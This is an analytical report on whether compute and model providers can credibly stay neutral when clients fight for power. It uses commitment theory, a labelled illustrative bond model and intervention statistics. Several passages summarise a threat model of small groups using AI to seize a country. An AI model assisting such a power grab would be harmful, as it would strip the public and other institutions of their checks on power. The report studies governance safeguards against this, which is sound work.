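# Can Outside Compute Providers Credibly Commit to Neutrality in Disputes over AI?

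## What outside providers control and what neutrality could mean

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is the computation done each time someone uses it. Few organisations own enough chips for either, so a ministry, political faction or AI company usually rents them or pays to use a finished model on someone else's machines. It is then the client of an outside provider, which supplies compute, models or some other critical input but is not a party to its client's disputes.

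That dependence is an ordinary commercial matter until the client gets into a fight for power. Then the provider can help one side, hurt the other, or promise to do neither. The promise is useful only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that others can expect the provider to keep it because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the provider worse off. Whether any provider can make such a commitment depends partly on what providers can do to a client and on what exactly a neutral provider would be promising.

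Few companies are in a position to promise neutrality. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All five are American, so they share a host state, meaning the state whose law and force a provider is subject to. Most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they train and run them on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore both a provider to the businesses that use its models and a client of the companies that own the data centres.

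### The supply chain and its levers

A chip maker designs and sells chips. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, though Google mainly uses chips of its own design. A cloud company houses huge numbers of chips, supplies power and cooling, and rents out time on them. A leased cluster is a block of linked machines that one client rents in full, often for years, and largely operates on its own. With a hosted model, the client's software sends a request over the internet, and the model's owner runs the model and returns an answer.

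Each owner has some version of the same six levers.

| Lever | Chip maker | Cloud company | Owner of a leased cluster | Owner of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops future deliveries | Closes the account | Cuts power or network; declines to renew | Revokes access; withholds newer models |
| Slow | Delays shipments and software updates | Caps the client's chips | Postpones repairs; narrows the network link | Limits requests or delays answers |
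| Favour others | Fills a rival's order first | Gives scarce chips to a partner | Leases the next cluster to someone else | Serves its own applications first |
| Inspect | Sees little after the sale | Sees billing and hardware data, and possibly content | Sees power use and traffic, more if it manages the machines | Can read requests and answers |
| Alter | Changes the chips' control software through updates | Changes the software beneath the client's work | Does the same if it manages the machines | Changes the model or what it refuses to do |
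| Disclose | Reveals who bought what | Hands over records and stored data | Hands over usage records | Hands over request logs |

A chip maker can refuse future orders but has very little control over chips it has already delivered. A client with enough working chips can carry on for years without another delivery. The owner of a hosted model, by contrast, can end service almost immediately. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts how Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, five days' notice in 2025 that Windsurf would lose access to Claude models.

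Ramzanali and Rajan worry as much about throttling, where the provider quietly makes the service worse, as about cutting a client off. Windsurf knew its access had been cut, but a throttled client has trouble telling a hostile supplier from a busy one. It is similarly hard for a client to tell when a provider is giving other customers priority. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a finding by the US Federal Trade Commission (the competition regulator) that a large cloud company had put a start-up's access to leading chips behind the needs of its partner, a big model developer. A provider can do this without cancelling a contract, because some customers have to wait in a shortage and the provider can choose which ones.

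*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud company could learn about a client's work from billing records and hardware measurements alone. The company could probably tell whether the client was training a large model or running one at scale, and estimate how much compute the job used. It could not check finer details, such as what data went into the training, without reading the client's code or data. Confidential computing, a form of hardware encryption meant to stop the operator from reading or altering a client's work, might let clients prove such details without exposing everything else. Even the coarse signals would interest an opponent, though, because a ministry whose inference use triples overnight has probably started a new operation.

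Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell other companies' models through their own cloud platforms, as the FTC described in its 2025 staff report on AI partnerships, so a client may depend on both the model's owner and the cloud company. Epoch AI notes that even the big cloud companies do not own every chip they use, so the client may also depend on a chip owner it has no direct dealings with. A neutrality promise from one of these companies does not bind the others. Downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, removes the model's owner from the daily running of the service, but the client still needs somewhere to run the model.

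### What a neutral provider would do

Suppose that after a disputed election in a republic, the president refuses to leave office and keeps control of the ministries. The assembly swears in his rival and controls the courts and several provinces. Both factions use AI for logistics and intelligence analysis. The ministries rent 10,000 chips from a foreign cloud company, and the assembly rents 500 from the same company. Each now asks for 5,000 more, but the company has only 5,000 to spare.

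If neutrality means abstention (supplying no party to the dispute), the company closes both accounts. The president loses twenty times as many chips as the assembly. But if he also has a state data centre, the loss may barely affect him, while the assembly loses all its computing power.

Impartial supply means supplying every party on the same terms. The company could offer each side half of its spare chips at the same price. If both bought their share, the president would have 12,500 chips and the assembly 3,000, which would cut his advantage from twenty to one to about four to one, and he would call the sale arming rebels. An auction would also offer everyone the same terms, but the side with the treasury would probably win all the chips.

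Under continuity, the company keeps existing services running regardless of its clients' dispute but sells nothing new, so the twenty-to-one ratio stays the same. Even this option, which seems the least political, requires someone to decide who the client is if the assembly's president appoints a new interior minister who asks the company for the passwords to the ministry's account.

A bare pledge to "stay neutral" commits a provider to very little. The provider could close, expand or freeze the accounts and defend any of these as keeping its word. A client that wants a reliable commitment must get the provider to specify which action it is promising, and for which accounts.

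Impartial supply has the most developed definition, which comes from work on competition between businesses. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a rule that would forbid model providers from unjustly or unreasonably varying access, price, speed or quality among "similarly situated" users, including the provider's own applications. Providers could still offer different tiers of service at different prices. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) compare the rule with the duties governments once placed on railroads, telegraphs and telephones.

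This rule seems workable for start-ups, but its exceptions make it a poor fit for a struggle for power. Ramzanali and Rajan would let providers refuse unlawful activity, misuse that creates security risks, and the AI efforts of adversarial nations. In the invented republic, each faction says the other is acting unlawfully. Between states, "adversarial" is one side's label for the other. A provider that uses these exceptions has to take a position on what the parties are fighting about.

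Continuity has a different weakness, which is that existing models fall behind newer ones. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end its supply to Cursor, a coding tool that the rocket and AI company SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes a shutoff on 12 November, the longest notice that the contract provided, with no access to future models in the meantime. Cursor would keep its current models for about eleven weeks but fall behind anyone with access to the next release. A provider that promises to keep existing service running therefore needs to specify whether "service" includes the next model.

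### Who is fighting whom

In a dispute between states, the provider is often based in one of them, and its client may be a whole government. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, reports a Computer Weekly analysis in which 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on large-scale cloud services in 2023/24, a market that American companies dominate. In a serious dispute between Britain and the United States, abstention would require those companies to stop serving the US government as well as the British one, and it is hard to imagine any of them trying. Stan also points to the CLOUD Act, an American statute that reaches data held by American companies abroad, so the British worry is about disclosure of data as well as loss of service.

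When factions within a state are in dispute, two people may claim to speak for the client under a single account and contract. A policy of continuing existing service doesn't settle which of them the provider should serve, and keeping the old list of authorised users favours whoever controlled the office first.

A fight over control of an AI company can raise the same question, with a board and a chief executive in place of the president and the assembly. The dispute can also be a takeover, as with Cursor. Suppliers more often have a financial stake in the outcome of these disputes. The FTC counted more than $20 billion of cumulative investment in the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build their own AI models. The same firm can be an AI company's compute supplier, shareholder and competitor, so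 the term "outside provider" fits it only loosely.

Some disputes are between an AI company and a government. The government may be the AI company's customer and regulator, and also the host state of the cloud company that the AI company runs on. If the dispute is about a model the AI company supplies, the AI company is a party and cannot be neutral. The question then is whether the cloud company can be neutral, and it may well be selling to both sides.

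### Could supply decide a contest?

All this matters more because losing a provider could be far worse than losing an office lease. That argument comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize a country.

Advanced AI would be good at designing weapons, breaking into computer systems, planning strategy and persuading people, all of which help people take power. If everyone had such systems, rival groups could keep each other in check, as they mostly do now, but a few people with exclusive access could outplan and outhack everyone else. They might not need much force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

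Forethought was mainly worried about executives and officials inside AI projects, who could reserve the best systems for themselves. The argument also applies to outside providers, because the number of copies of an AI system a faction can run depends on how many chips it can get. Forethought's report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. A provider that serves one faction and refuses the other could create the exclusive access that Forethought feared. A provider that refuses both could have the same effect if one faction already has its own data centre.

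Several of the premises are forecasts, and Forethought presents them that way:

- AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power. The systems of April 2025 fell far short of this.
- The number of leading AI projects will shrink, because training costs keep rising and because governments may merge projects for security reasons.
- AI will automate its own research, so that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in capability.

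The report had firmer evidence about the present. Only three companies had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions, and developers were already using new models internally for months before releasing them. These facts show concentration at the top, but not that it will get worse or would be enough to win a coup.

There is also some evidence that a single supplier would not be decisive. The leading developers leave a lot of the world's AI compute unused, as Epoch AI points out, so a faction that one provider turns away might find chips elsewhere. However, Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. Spare chips would also help less if the faction needed the best model, which only its owner can supply. In a coup that lasts two days, who can still log in to a hosted model might decide the outcome, but a chip delivery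 due months later would not.

Forethought proposes sharing access to AI capabilities, with harmless ones going to the public and dangerous ones to several independent bodies, such as auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government. This resembles impartial supply, but Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and to alert independent parties when someone asks for such help. A provider that follows this advice deliberately sides with the constitutional order against anyone trying to overthrow it. That is probably the right choice, but a client that describes its coup as restoring order will not regard the provider as neutral.

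### Providers as police

Heim and colleagues go further and want governments to use compute providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, much as they already use banks against money laundering. Providers would secure AI systems against theft, record how much compute each client uses, and verify that clients are doing what they claim. They would also act against clients who break the rules, for example by reporting them, slowing their work, giving them fewer chips or closing their accounts. The proposal covers only clients with enough compute to build or deploy the most capable models, and these clients' disputes are also the most likely to matter.

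Much of this is already practical. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, but shutting down one particular model would require the provider to look at a client's code or data. Their worked example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110), was in force when they wrote, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The case for using providers this way does not depend on that order, since any government that wants to regulate AI will notice that a handful of companies control access to computing power.

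A provider that polices its clients cannot ignore what they do. Once it has confirmed that a ministry is training a very large model during a constitutional crisis, continuing to serve it is a decision, and the other faction will treat it as one. Policing most directly undermines continuity of service, because a provider that enforces rules must be willing to interrupt it. The provider can still supply compute impartially if the same rules apply to every client and no party to the dispute writes them.

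That last condition is the hardest to meet. Heim and colleagues accept that reporting duties carry a risk of government overreach, and they want providers to act on intelligence from law enforcement as well as on their own checks. In the hypothetical republic, the president's police and the assembly's courts would each send the company a file on the other, and each would claim to be the government whose rules the company had agreed to enforce.

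## When a promise of neutrality is believable

Suppose that before the election, the cloud company in the invented republic announced that it would supply every party on the same terms, and meant it, because it wanted everyone's business. Then the president, now trying to stay in office, offers it every government computing contract for the next decade in return for all 5,000 spare chips. The assembly needs to know what the company will want after hearing that offer, and it can infer very little about that from the company's sincerity when it made the announcement.

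North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe the general problem. Two parties can both have good reasons to strike a bargain even though one of them can gain by breaking it later. If they foresee this, they can try to change the later incentives in advance.

### Ways to bind a provider

The most direct way to make a promise of neutrality believable is to give up the ability to break it. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain bargaining power by removing their own options. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy whatever makes the island useful. A compute provider could hand a client full control of a cluster, or install hardware that the provider cannot override, though such engineering has limits.

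If the option has to stay open, the provider can make it expensive to use. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he won't go above $16,000. He bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than that. Going above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he no longer has a reason to do it. A provider could do the same by posting a bond, meaning money or assets that it forfeits if it breaks its promise.

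But the seller can go to the third party, threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that nobody could afford to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagined institutions whose business was holding such commitments and that would go out of business if they ever renegotiated one.

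A hostage works like a bond that the other party already holds. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) connects believable promises in trade to irreversible, specialised investments that each side makes to protect the relationship. For example, a cloud company might build a data centre in the republic that it could not move or easily sell, and the republic might pay years of rent in advance, so that each would have something to lose.

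A hostage doesn't secure a promise if the giver doesn't much mind losing it or the holder would never harm it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son as security for an agreement. John broke the agreement and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more, and Stephen could not bring himself to do it. A data centre has a similar weakness as a hostage, since it may stop working without the company's staff and software if a government seizes it. In a civil conflict, whoever holds the land also holds the data centre, and that may not be the side that the company wronged.

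Reputation can make a promise believable without a hostage or a court. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when it does. They imagined firms selling goods whose quality customers could not check before buying. There was no legal enforcement, and managers cared only about money. A firm that cheats gains once, then every customer finds out and stops buying. It stays honest only if the present value of the future profits it would lose is larger than that gain.

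Klein and Leffler found that a perfectly competitive price is too low to keep a firm honest. It leaves no future profit to protect, so the firm cheats even though everyone will find out. Customers have to pay a premium to give the firm something to lose. Applied to compute, this means that reliable neutrality costs money, and that a provider renting out chips at a tiny margin is risky to rely on.

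Reputation is also worth less to someone who may not survive to benefit from it. As North and Weingast point out, early modern kings at war often defaulted because keeping the lenders' money now mattered more than being able to borrow later. Medieval rulers also turned on their creditors when a better source of funds appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A provider has a similar temptation to turn on a small client that is in a dispute with a potential big client.

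North and Weingast favoured an institution that stops the ruler from changing the terms unilaterally. In 1604–5 the English Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 at the end of 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented the people whose wealth was at risk. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast took as a sign that lenders believed the new promises.

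Historians dispute how much the revolution achieved. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The article argues that a different set of constitutional reforms mattered. The English case is therefore weaker evidence for the idea of binding institutions than the jump in borrowing suggests.

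A provider could copy the arrangement by letting its clients choose trustees who could veto changes to its supply terms. The veto would help most in a crisis, when the provider's managers no longer cared about future customers.

### Promises that fail when power shifts

All these methods depend on the penalty still existing after the provider breaks its word. That assumption is weak when the dispute is about who will hold power.

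Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked why states fight. War destroys things, so there is always some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if one side is weak now but will soon be strong. The weak side can promise to accept a small share, but once it is strong it will want more and be able to take it. Its opponent foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

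Bargaining can fail when power shifts far enough and fast enough. In one of Powell's examples, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and both sides care enough about the future. Bargaining then fails if the rising side's chance of victory is about to jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Powell shows that similar logic can lead a faction inside a state to choose war when a victory would help it keep office.

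A large delivery of chips, or sudden access to a much better model, could cause such a jump. An unreliable provider is then dangerous even before it does anything wrong. If the assembly expects the company to give in to the president next month, the assembly has a reason to act before then.

### A small model of the provider's choice

The model below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented. It shows how large a bond would keep a provider neutral when one client asks for forbidden help. In the republic, the president is that client, and the help would harm the assembly.

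- *w₀* is the client's chance of winning if the provider stays neutral, and *w₁* is its chance with the provider's help.
- *Z* is what the provider gains if the client wins.
- *q* is the probability that outsiders detect the breach, and *V* is the value of the reputation that the provider then loses.
- *B* is the bond. The assembly can collect it only if the president loses, because a victorious president would control the courts and cancel the debt.
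- *S* is what the host state charges the provider for staying neutral, perhaps through fines or lost contracts.

A neutral provider expects to end up with *w₀Z* − *S*. A provider that helps expects *w₁Z*, minus *qV* for its reputation and *q*(1 − *w₁*)*B* for the bond. Neutrality therefore pays at least as well as helping when

*q*[(1 − *w₁*)*B* + *V*] ≥ (*w₁* − *w₀*)*Z* + *S*

Suppose the president starts with a 40% chance of winning, and his victory would be worth $50bn to the company. The chance of detection is 50%, the company's reputation is worth $5bn, and the host state imposes no penalty.

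If the help raises the president's chance to 60%, the company expects to gain $10bn by giving it. The risk to its reputation offsets $2.5bn of that, so the expected loss of the bond has to offset the other $7.5bn. The company loses the bond only if someone detects the breach and the president also loses, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The bond must be $7.5bn ÷ 0.2, or $37.5bn.

If the help raises the president's chance to 90%, the expected gain is $25bn. The probability of losing the bond is now only 5%, and the bond would have to be $450bn, more than any company could plausibly set aside.

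| Client's chance of winning with help | Provider's expected gain from helping | Bond needed if the winner can cancel it | Bond needed if the winner cannot cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5bn | $10bn | $5bn |
| 60% | $10bn | $37.5bn | $15bn |
| 75% | $17.5bn | $120bn | $30bn |
| 90% | $25bn | $450bn | $45bn |
| 99% | $29.5bn | $5,400bn | $54bn |

If the winner of a dispute can cancel the penalty for breaking a promise of neutrality, the penalty deters a provider less as the provider's help becomes more decisive. Decisive help makes breaking the promise more profitable and also makes it likely that the people owed the penalty will be unable to collect it. Reputation alone is enough to keep the provider neutral only while its help would raise the president's chance of winning to 45% or less.

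The last column shows the bond required if a third party beyond the winner's reach holds it. The provider then forfeits the bond after any detected breach, whoever wins, so 1 − *w₁* in the formula becomes 1. At a 90% chance of victory, the required bond falls from $450bn to $45bn. That is still a huge sum, but who holds the bond matters much more than any plausible increase in its size.

Finding such a third party is difficult. A foreign bank may be beyond the president's reach but within the host state's. The interested parties can also try to buy the holder off, as Schelling's house buyer shows. If the assembly's leaders are dead or in prison, nobody may be left to receive the money, so the contract should name another recipient, such as a fund for refugees. If the president won, he would also control the local records and witnesses. If that cut the chance of detection after a win from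 50% to 25%, even the safe bond would have to rise from $45bn to about $86bn.

Pressure from the host state makes these problems worse, because each extra $1bn the state charges for neutrality adds $2bn to the size of a safe bond. If the winner can cancel the bond, the increase is $5bn when the provider's help raises the client's chance of winning to 60%, and $20bn when it raises that chance to 90%. The state can also wait to see the bond before setting its price. A government that can close the company can make neutrality cost as much as the company is worth.

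Powell's argument also weakens the president's offer, because that offer is a promise too. Once he has won, he may decide he no longer needs to reward the company. If the company thinks there is only a 50% chance of being paid, *Z* falls to $25bn, and the safe bond at a 90% chance of victory falls from $45bn to $20bn. But shares that a provider already owns in its client would gain value without any further promise from the client, so a provider with a large stake in one side is harder to trust.

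### Repeat business, other clients and uncertainty

The model treats reputation as a fixed sum, but a provider that loses its reputation loses a stream of future profits. Without a bond, that stream would have to be worth $50bn today to rule out help that raises the president's chance to 90%. At an interest rate of 5%, that is $2.5bn of lost profit every year, forever. Managers who expect to lose their jobs soon, or who doubt that the company will survive the crisis, might discount the future at 25%. The same stream would then be worth only $10bn to them, which is too little to make the promise believable.

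The prospect of future business protects neutrality much better in an ordinary commercial dispute than in a fight that one side will not survive, because some of that business disappears with the loser. The assembly can threaten never to buy from the company again, but this matters little if the company's help has just removed the assembly from power and the winner has years of contracts to give.

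Schelling proposed breaking large promises into small ones so that neither side risks much at once. The company could release chips to both factions in weekly batches, and each faction could check the last batch before relying on the next. In the model, a favour that raises the president's chance by one percentage point is worth $0.5bn to the company and puts $2.5bn of reputation at risk, so it isn't worth doing. Powell discusses a similar result for territory, where rivals can avoid war through a series of small concessions but may fight over a mountain pass if handing it over would change the military balance all at once. Small batches don't help if the provider can still make one decisive delivery, or if the coup will be over before the second batch arrives.

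Having several clients should make a company's promise more believable, since betraying one client would alarm the rest. Suppose this raises the value of the company's reputation from $5bn to $20bn. The company then needs no bond if its help would raise the president's chance of winning to 60%. If its help would raise that chance to 90%, the company would still need a bond of $300bn if the winner could cancel the bond, and $30bn if he could not.

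This argument relies on Klein and Leffler's assumption that every customer learns of a breach and can punish it. Real clients may never notice that the company quietly slowed a rival's service, or they may notice and decide that the victim deserved it. Angry clients may also have few alternatives. The five largest owners of AI compute all answer to the same host state, so switching between them does little against a breach that state ordered.

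It makes a bigger difference if both factions are valuable clients. If the company would gain $50bn from a presidential victory and $40bn from an assembly victory, it has only the $10bn difference at stake. A safe bond of $5bn would then be enough to keep it neutral, even if its help would raise the president's chance of winning to 90%. Balancing a provider's interests in advance is therefore much cheaper than punishing it afterwards. But the balance may not last, because either faction can raise its offer once the fighting starts.

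The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. In practice the provider acts on its own estimate, which its clients cannot see. For example, the parties may set a cancellable bond of $37.5bn because they think the provider's help would raise the president's chance to 60%. If the provider privately thinks the figure is 90%, it expects to gain $25bn from the breach and lose about $4.4bn. Heim and colleagues' work on billing and hardware records suggests that the provider might have good grounds for its estimate, since it can see roughly how much computing each side is doing.

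Honest uncertainty is less of a problem. A company that is indifferent to risk and thinks 60% and 90% equally likely will behave as if the figure were 75%, for which the table gives a cancellable bond of $120bn. A cautious company would need a smaller bond because it would worry more about the chance of a huge loss, while an overconfident one would need a larger bond. Clients should base the bond on the highest estimate the provider might have of its own importance, which could make the bond too expensive for the provider to accept.

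### Neutrality towards a usurper

There is a good case that a provider should sometimes break its promise of neutrality. If one side is the lawful government and the other has used soldiers to seize the ministries, supplying both on equal terms helps the soldiers and harms the people they arrest, even if the provider calls this neutrality.

A promise that everyone believes may even encourage a coup. Plotters normally have to worry that suppliers will abandon them, but a provider that has committed to continue service removes this worry. The $45bn bond makes this worse, because the provider would forfeit it by refusing to serve the usurper.

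Defenders of neutrality can reply that providers are bad judges of who is lawful. A foreign company may have staff in a city that one side controls and tens of billions of dollars at stake. If it claims the right to choose the lawful side, both factions will bribe and threaten it. Even a lawful government might hesitate to depend on a foreign company that could one day declare it illegitimate.

This reply is persuasive when legality is in real doubt, but it doesn't justify serving a junta that has shot the election officials. The objection therefore rules out an unconditional promise of neutrality, but it doesn't show that the provider should decide each case as it arises. A provider can announce in advance that it will treat political parties and branches of government equally, but will stop serving anyone who takes office by force.

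Such a policy sides with constitutional government, as Forethought wanted AI systems to do, and it can still be credible. Schelling's examples of staking a reputation on a principle included refusing to recognise governments imposed by force. The policy combines a promise to lawful clients with a threat to anyone planning a coup, and the threat might deter some coups.

### Who should judge the exceptions

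Whether the promise is believable then depends on who decides that someone has taken office by force. The simplest arrangement is to let the provider decide. It can act within minutes, it knows its own systems, and it may notice changes in how the client uses them before anyone else does.

A provider with a right to make exceptions has an excuse for every breach. Schelling warned that any visible room for discretion weakens a threat, because everyone expects the person making it to find a way out. His example was the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies. The announcement was hard to believe because the agency had never fixed what each country would get otherwise, so nobody could check whether it had kept its word.

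The model gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose the company can pass off half of the breaches that outsiders detect as justified exceptions. The effective chance of punishment then falls from 50% to 25%, and when help raises the president's chance to 90%, the safe bond must rise from $45bn to $95bn. Even an entirely honest company would have to post the larger bond, because its clients can't know that it is honest.

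An outside body could decide instead. Powell notes that binding arbitration can spare both parties a fight, but offers little if the loser can ignore the ruling. The provider would therefore have to agree in advance that a ruling settles whether it pays the bond. It would forfeit the bond if it cut off a client without a ruling, or kept serving a client after a ruling against that client.

The body's members should be appointed before any dispute, since a faction that benefits from delay will refuse to appoint anyone once a dispute begins. They should have no financial stake in the outcome and should live outside both the client's country and the host state. Otherwise the president or the host state can pressure them as easily as the company.

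They also need a question narrow enough to answer quickly. Deciding who the legitimate government is could take years, while deciding whether anyone has used armed force to stop the assembly from meeting might take a day. Schelling recommended this approach for threats in general, attaching the penalty to an act that everyone can see, even if the choice of act is somewhat arbitrary. However, a careful usurper can avoid the acts that a narrow question covers. The president might leave the assembly's doors open and get a friendly judge to cancel its powers.

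The provider can act faster than the body. If the coup lasts two days and the body needs three to decide, its ruling will come too late. One compromise is to let the provider refuse new help to either side while the body deliberates, but require it to keep existing services running. This stops the provider from handing the president 5,000 more chips on the first night. But it also leaves him with whatever advantage he already had, and if soldiers hold the ministry, they keep its computing power until the ruling.

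For most disputes, the outside body is still the better choice. It will make mistakes, but neither faction can change its answer by offering the provider a contract. Letting the provider decide makes more sense in emergencies that leave only hours to act, and it is safest if the provider's decision expires after a few days unless the outside body confirms it.

Neither arrangement protects the company from its own host state. If the outside body rules for the assembly and the host state orders the company to keep serving the president, the company has to disobey one of them. The host state can arrest the company's directors, which is a stronger threat than losing the bond to the outside body.

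## Statistical studies of outside support and of kept promises

The model above used invented figures for how much a provider's help would raise its client's chance of winning, and there have been too few fights over compute to measure the real effect. The closest substitute is the record of foreign states that took sides in wars and elections. Political scientists have also counted how often states keep their formal promises once a war begins, which gives a rough idea of how reliable a promise of neutrality might be.

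### Foreign help in civil wars

*Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process* (Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce, 2008) examines civil wars between 1816 and 1997. It uses a competing risks method, which estimates separately how quickly wars tend to end in a government victory, an opposition victory or a settlement. Foreign help for one side brought that side's victory sooner, but help for either side delayed a settlement. The aided side should therefore be more likely to win, unless the help also speeds up its opponent's victory. The paper doesn't provide a figure to replace the model's 60% or 90%.

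Fearon and Laitin, in *Civil War Termination* (2013), picked 30 civil wars at random and traced how each ended. They found that a change in foreign intervention commonly ended the war by suddenly making one side much stronger or weaker than the other. Thirty histories can't give a precise estimate, and each depends on the historian's judgement about causes. But the finding matters for a provider that chooses to abstain only after the fighting starts, because closing both sides' accounts would cause the same kind of shock to whichever side relied more on the provider.

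The evidence on supplying both sides is thinner. In a newer working paper, Han examined conflicts from 1975 to 2017 with a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the chance that a war ends at any moment. Wars lasted longer when different states backed opposing sides, especially when those states were rivals. A single company selling to both factions has no rival sponsor to outdo, so the result may not apply to impartial supply. A 2022 master's thesis found that wars were shorter when both sides had similar amounts of support that they could convert to other uses.

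### Money, weapons and troops

The kind of support also matters. *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed, 2017) found that wars were less likely to end when rebels received fungible support, meaning resources they can put to many uses, such as money or weapons. Other kinds of support had no such effect or the opposite one. *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a summary of the research in Peace Science Digest, reports that wars in which rebels received money were less than half as likely to end, and that three statistical approaches gave the same pattern. Wars were shorter when foreign troops fought for rebels and longer when they fought for governments.

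Sawyer and colleagues explain this by how well the government can judge the rebels' strength. To settle, it has to offer them roughly what they could expect to get by fighting, which depends on how strong they are. It can count foreign troops approximately, but if the rebels receive cash, it can't tell how much of the money will turn into fighting power, because they might buy rifles or bribe officials. It may therefore keep fighting, betting that the rebels are weak. The money also makes it easier for the rebels to continue and harder for them to promise convincingly that they will stop.

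This explanation fits money better than weapons. Rebels can trade weapons or pass them on, but a government that learns of a shipment has a fair idea of what it is for.

Compute looks a lot like money here. The assembly in the invented republic could use 5,000 extra chips to plan supply convoys or write propaganda, or leave them idle because it has no engineers, and the president would not know which. He also might not know how good the assembly's newest model is. If he reacts as the governments in these wars did, he will be slow to offer a settlement.

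On the other hand, chips are only useful for computing, so a faction can't pay its soldiers with them unless it finds someone to rent them to. The provider can also measure the use of rented chips and switch them off, while a state can do neither with cash it has already sent to rebels. The provider could publish each side's usage to reduce the uncertainty, but this would reveal information its clients wanted to keep secret.

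| Support | Uses open to the recipient | What the opponent can judge | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost anything | Very little | Only future payments |
| Weapons | Fighting, trade | Roughly what they add | Only future deliveries |
| Troops | Mostly fighting | Numbers, and some of their quality | The troops themselves |
| Delivered chips | Many computing jobs, resale | Very little | Only future deliveries |
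| Rented chips | Many computing jobs | Very little, unless the provider publishes usage | The whole service |
| Hosted model | Whatever the model can and will do | Very little | The whole service |

Rented compute is therefore hard for an opponent to judge, like money, and easy for the supplier to withdraw, like troops. The uncertainty could keep the two factions from settling for months, and then a cut-off could decide the war in a day. This is an argument for continuity over abstention once a conflict has begun.

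### Sponsored governments and elections

Outside support doesn't always keep a client in power. In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) studied every autocratic government that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with how long a regime survived. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Casey's explanation is that the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective measures against military coups, while the Western powers left theirs vulnerable to them.

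Casey has since discussed how military aid can destabilise an autocrat as well as protect him, in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024). Other researchers have recently argued that defence cooperation agreements do make governments safer, because the benefits help keep their armed forces content. If the main threat to the president is his own generals, extra chips may do little for him unless they help him watch the generals.

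The most precise estimate comes from a study of elections. Levin (2016), in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, counted 938 competitive national elections in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened for one side 117 times, or in about one election in nine. Levin used a regression to predict the incumbent's vote share from the previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and other factors, then added whether a great power had helped the incumbent or a challenger.

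In the 698 elections with enough data, outside help raised the aided side's vote share by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The standard error was 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6. The estimate hardly changed when Levin compared only elections within the same country (3.0 points) or left out elections with serious fraud (3.1). HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports that his later work, which covers more than 180 interventions, still gives an average gain of 3%.

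Levin calculates that moving 3% of the vote from the winner to the loser would have changed the result of seven of the fourteen US presidential elections since 1960. Suppose a race is even and forecasts of a candidate's vote share have a standard deviation of four points. An extra 3.2 points would raise the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 79%. With the model's other numbers unchanged, the safe bond would be about $24bn. But at the two ends of Levin's confidence interval, the chance of winning would be 58% or 92%, and the safe bond would be $3bn or $37bn. That range is so wide that nobody could set the bond with much confidence, even with data from hundreds of elections.

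Levin also found that open interventions helped more than secret ones. A great power acting openly can make promises and threats to the whole electorate, whereas a secret operation has to stay small enough to deny. Secret throttling by a compute provider has a similar limit, because the client is more likely to notice a large slowdown.

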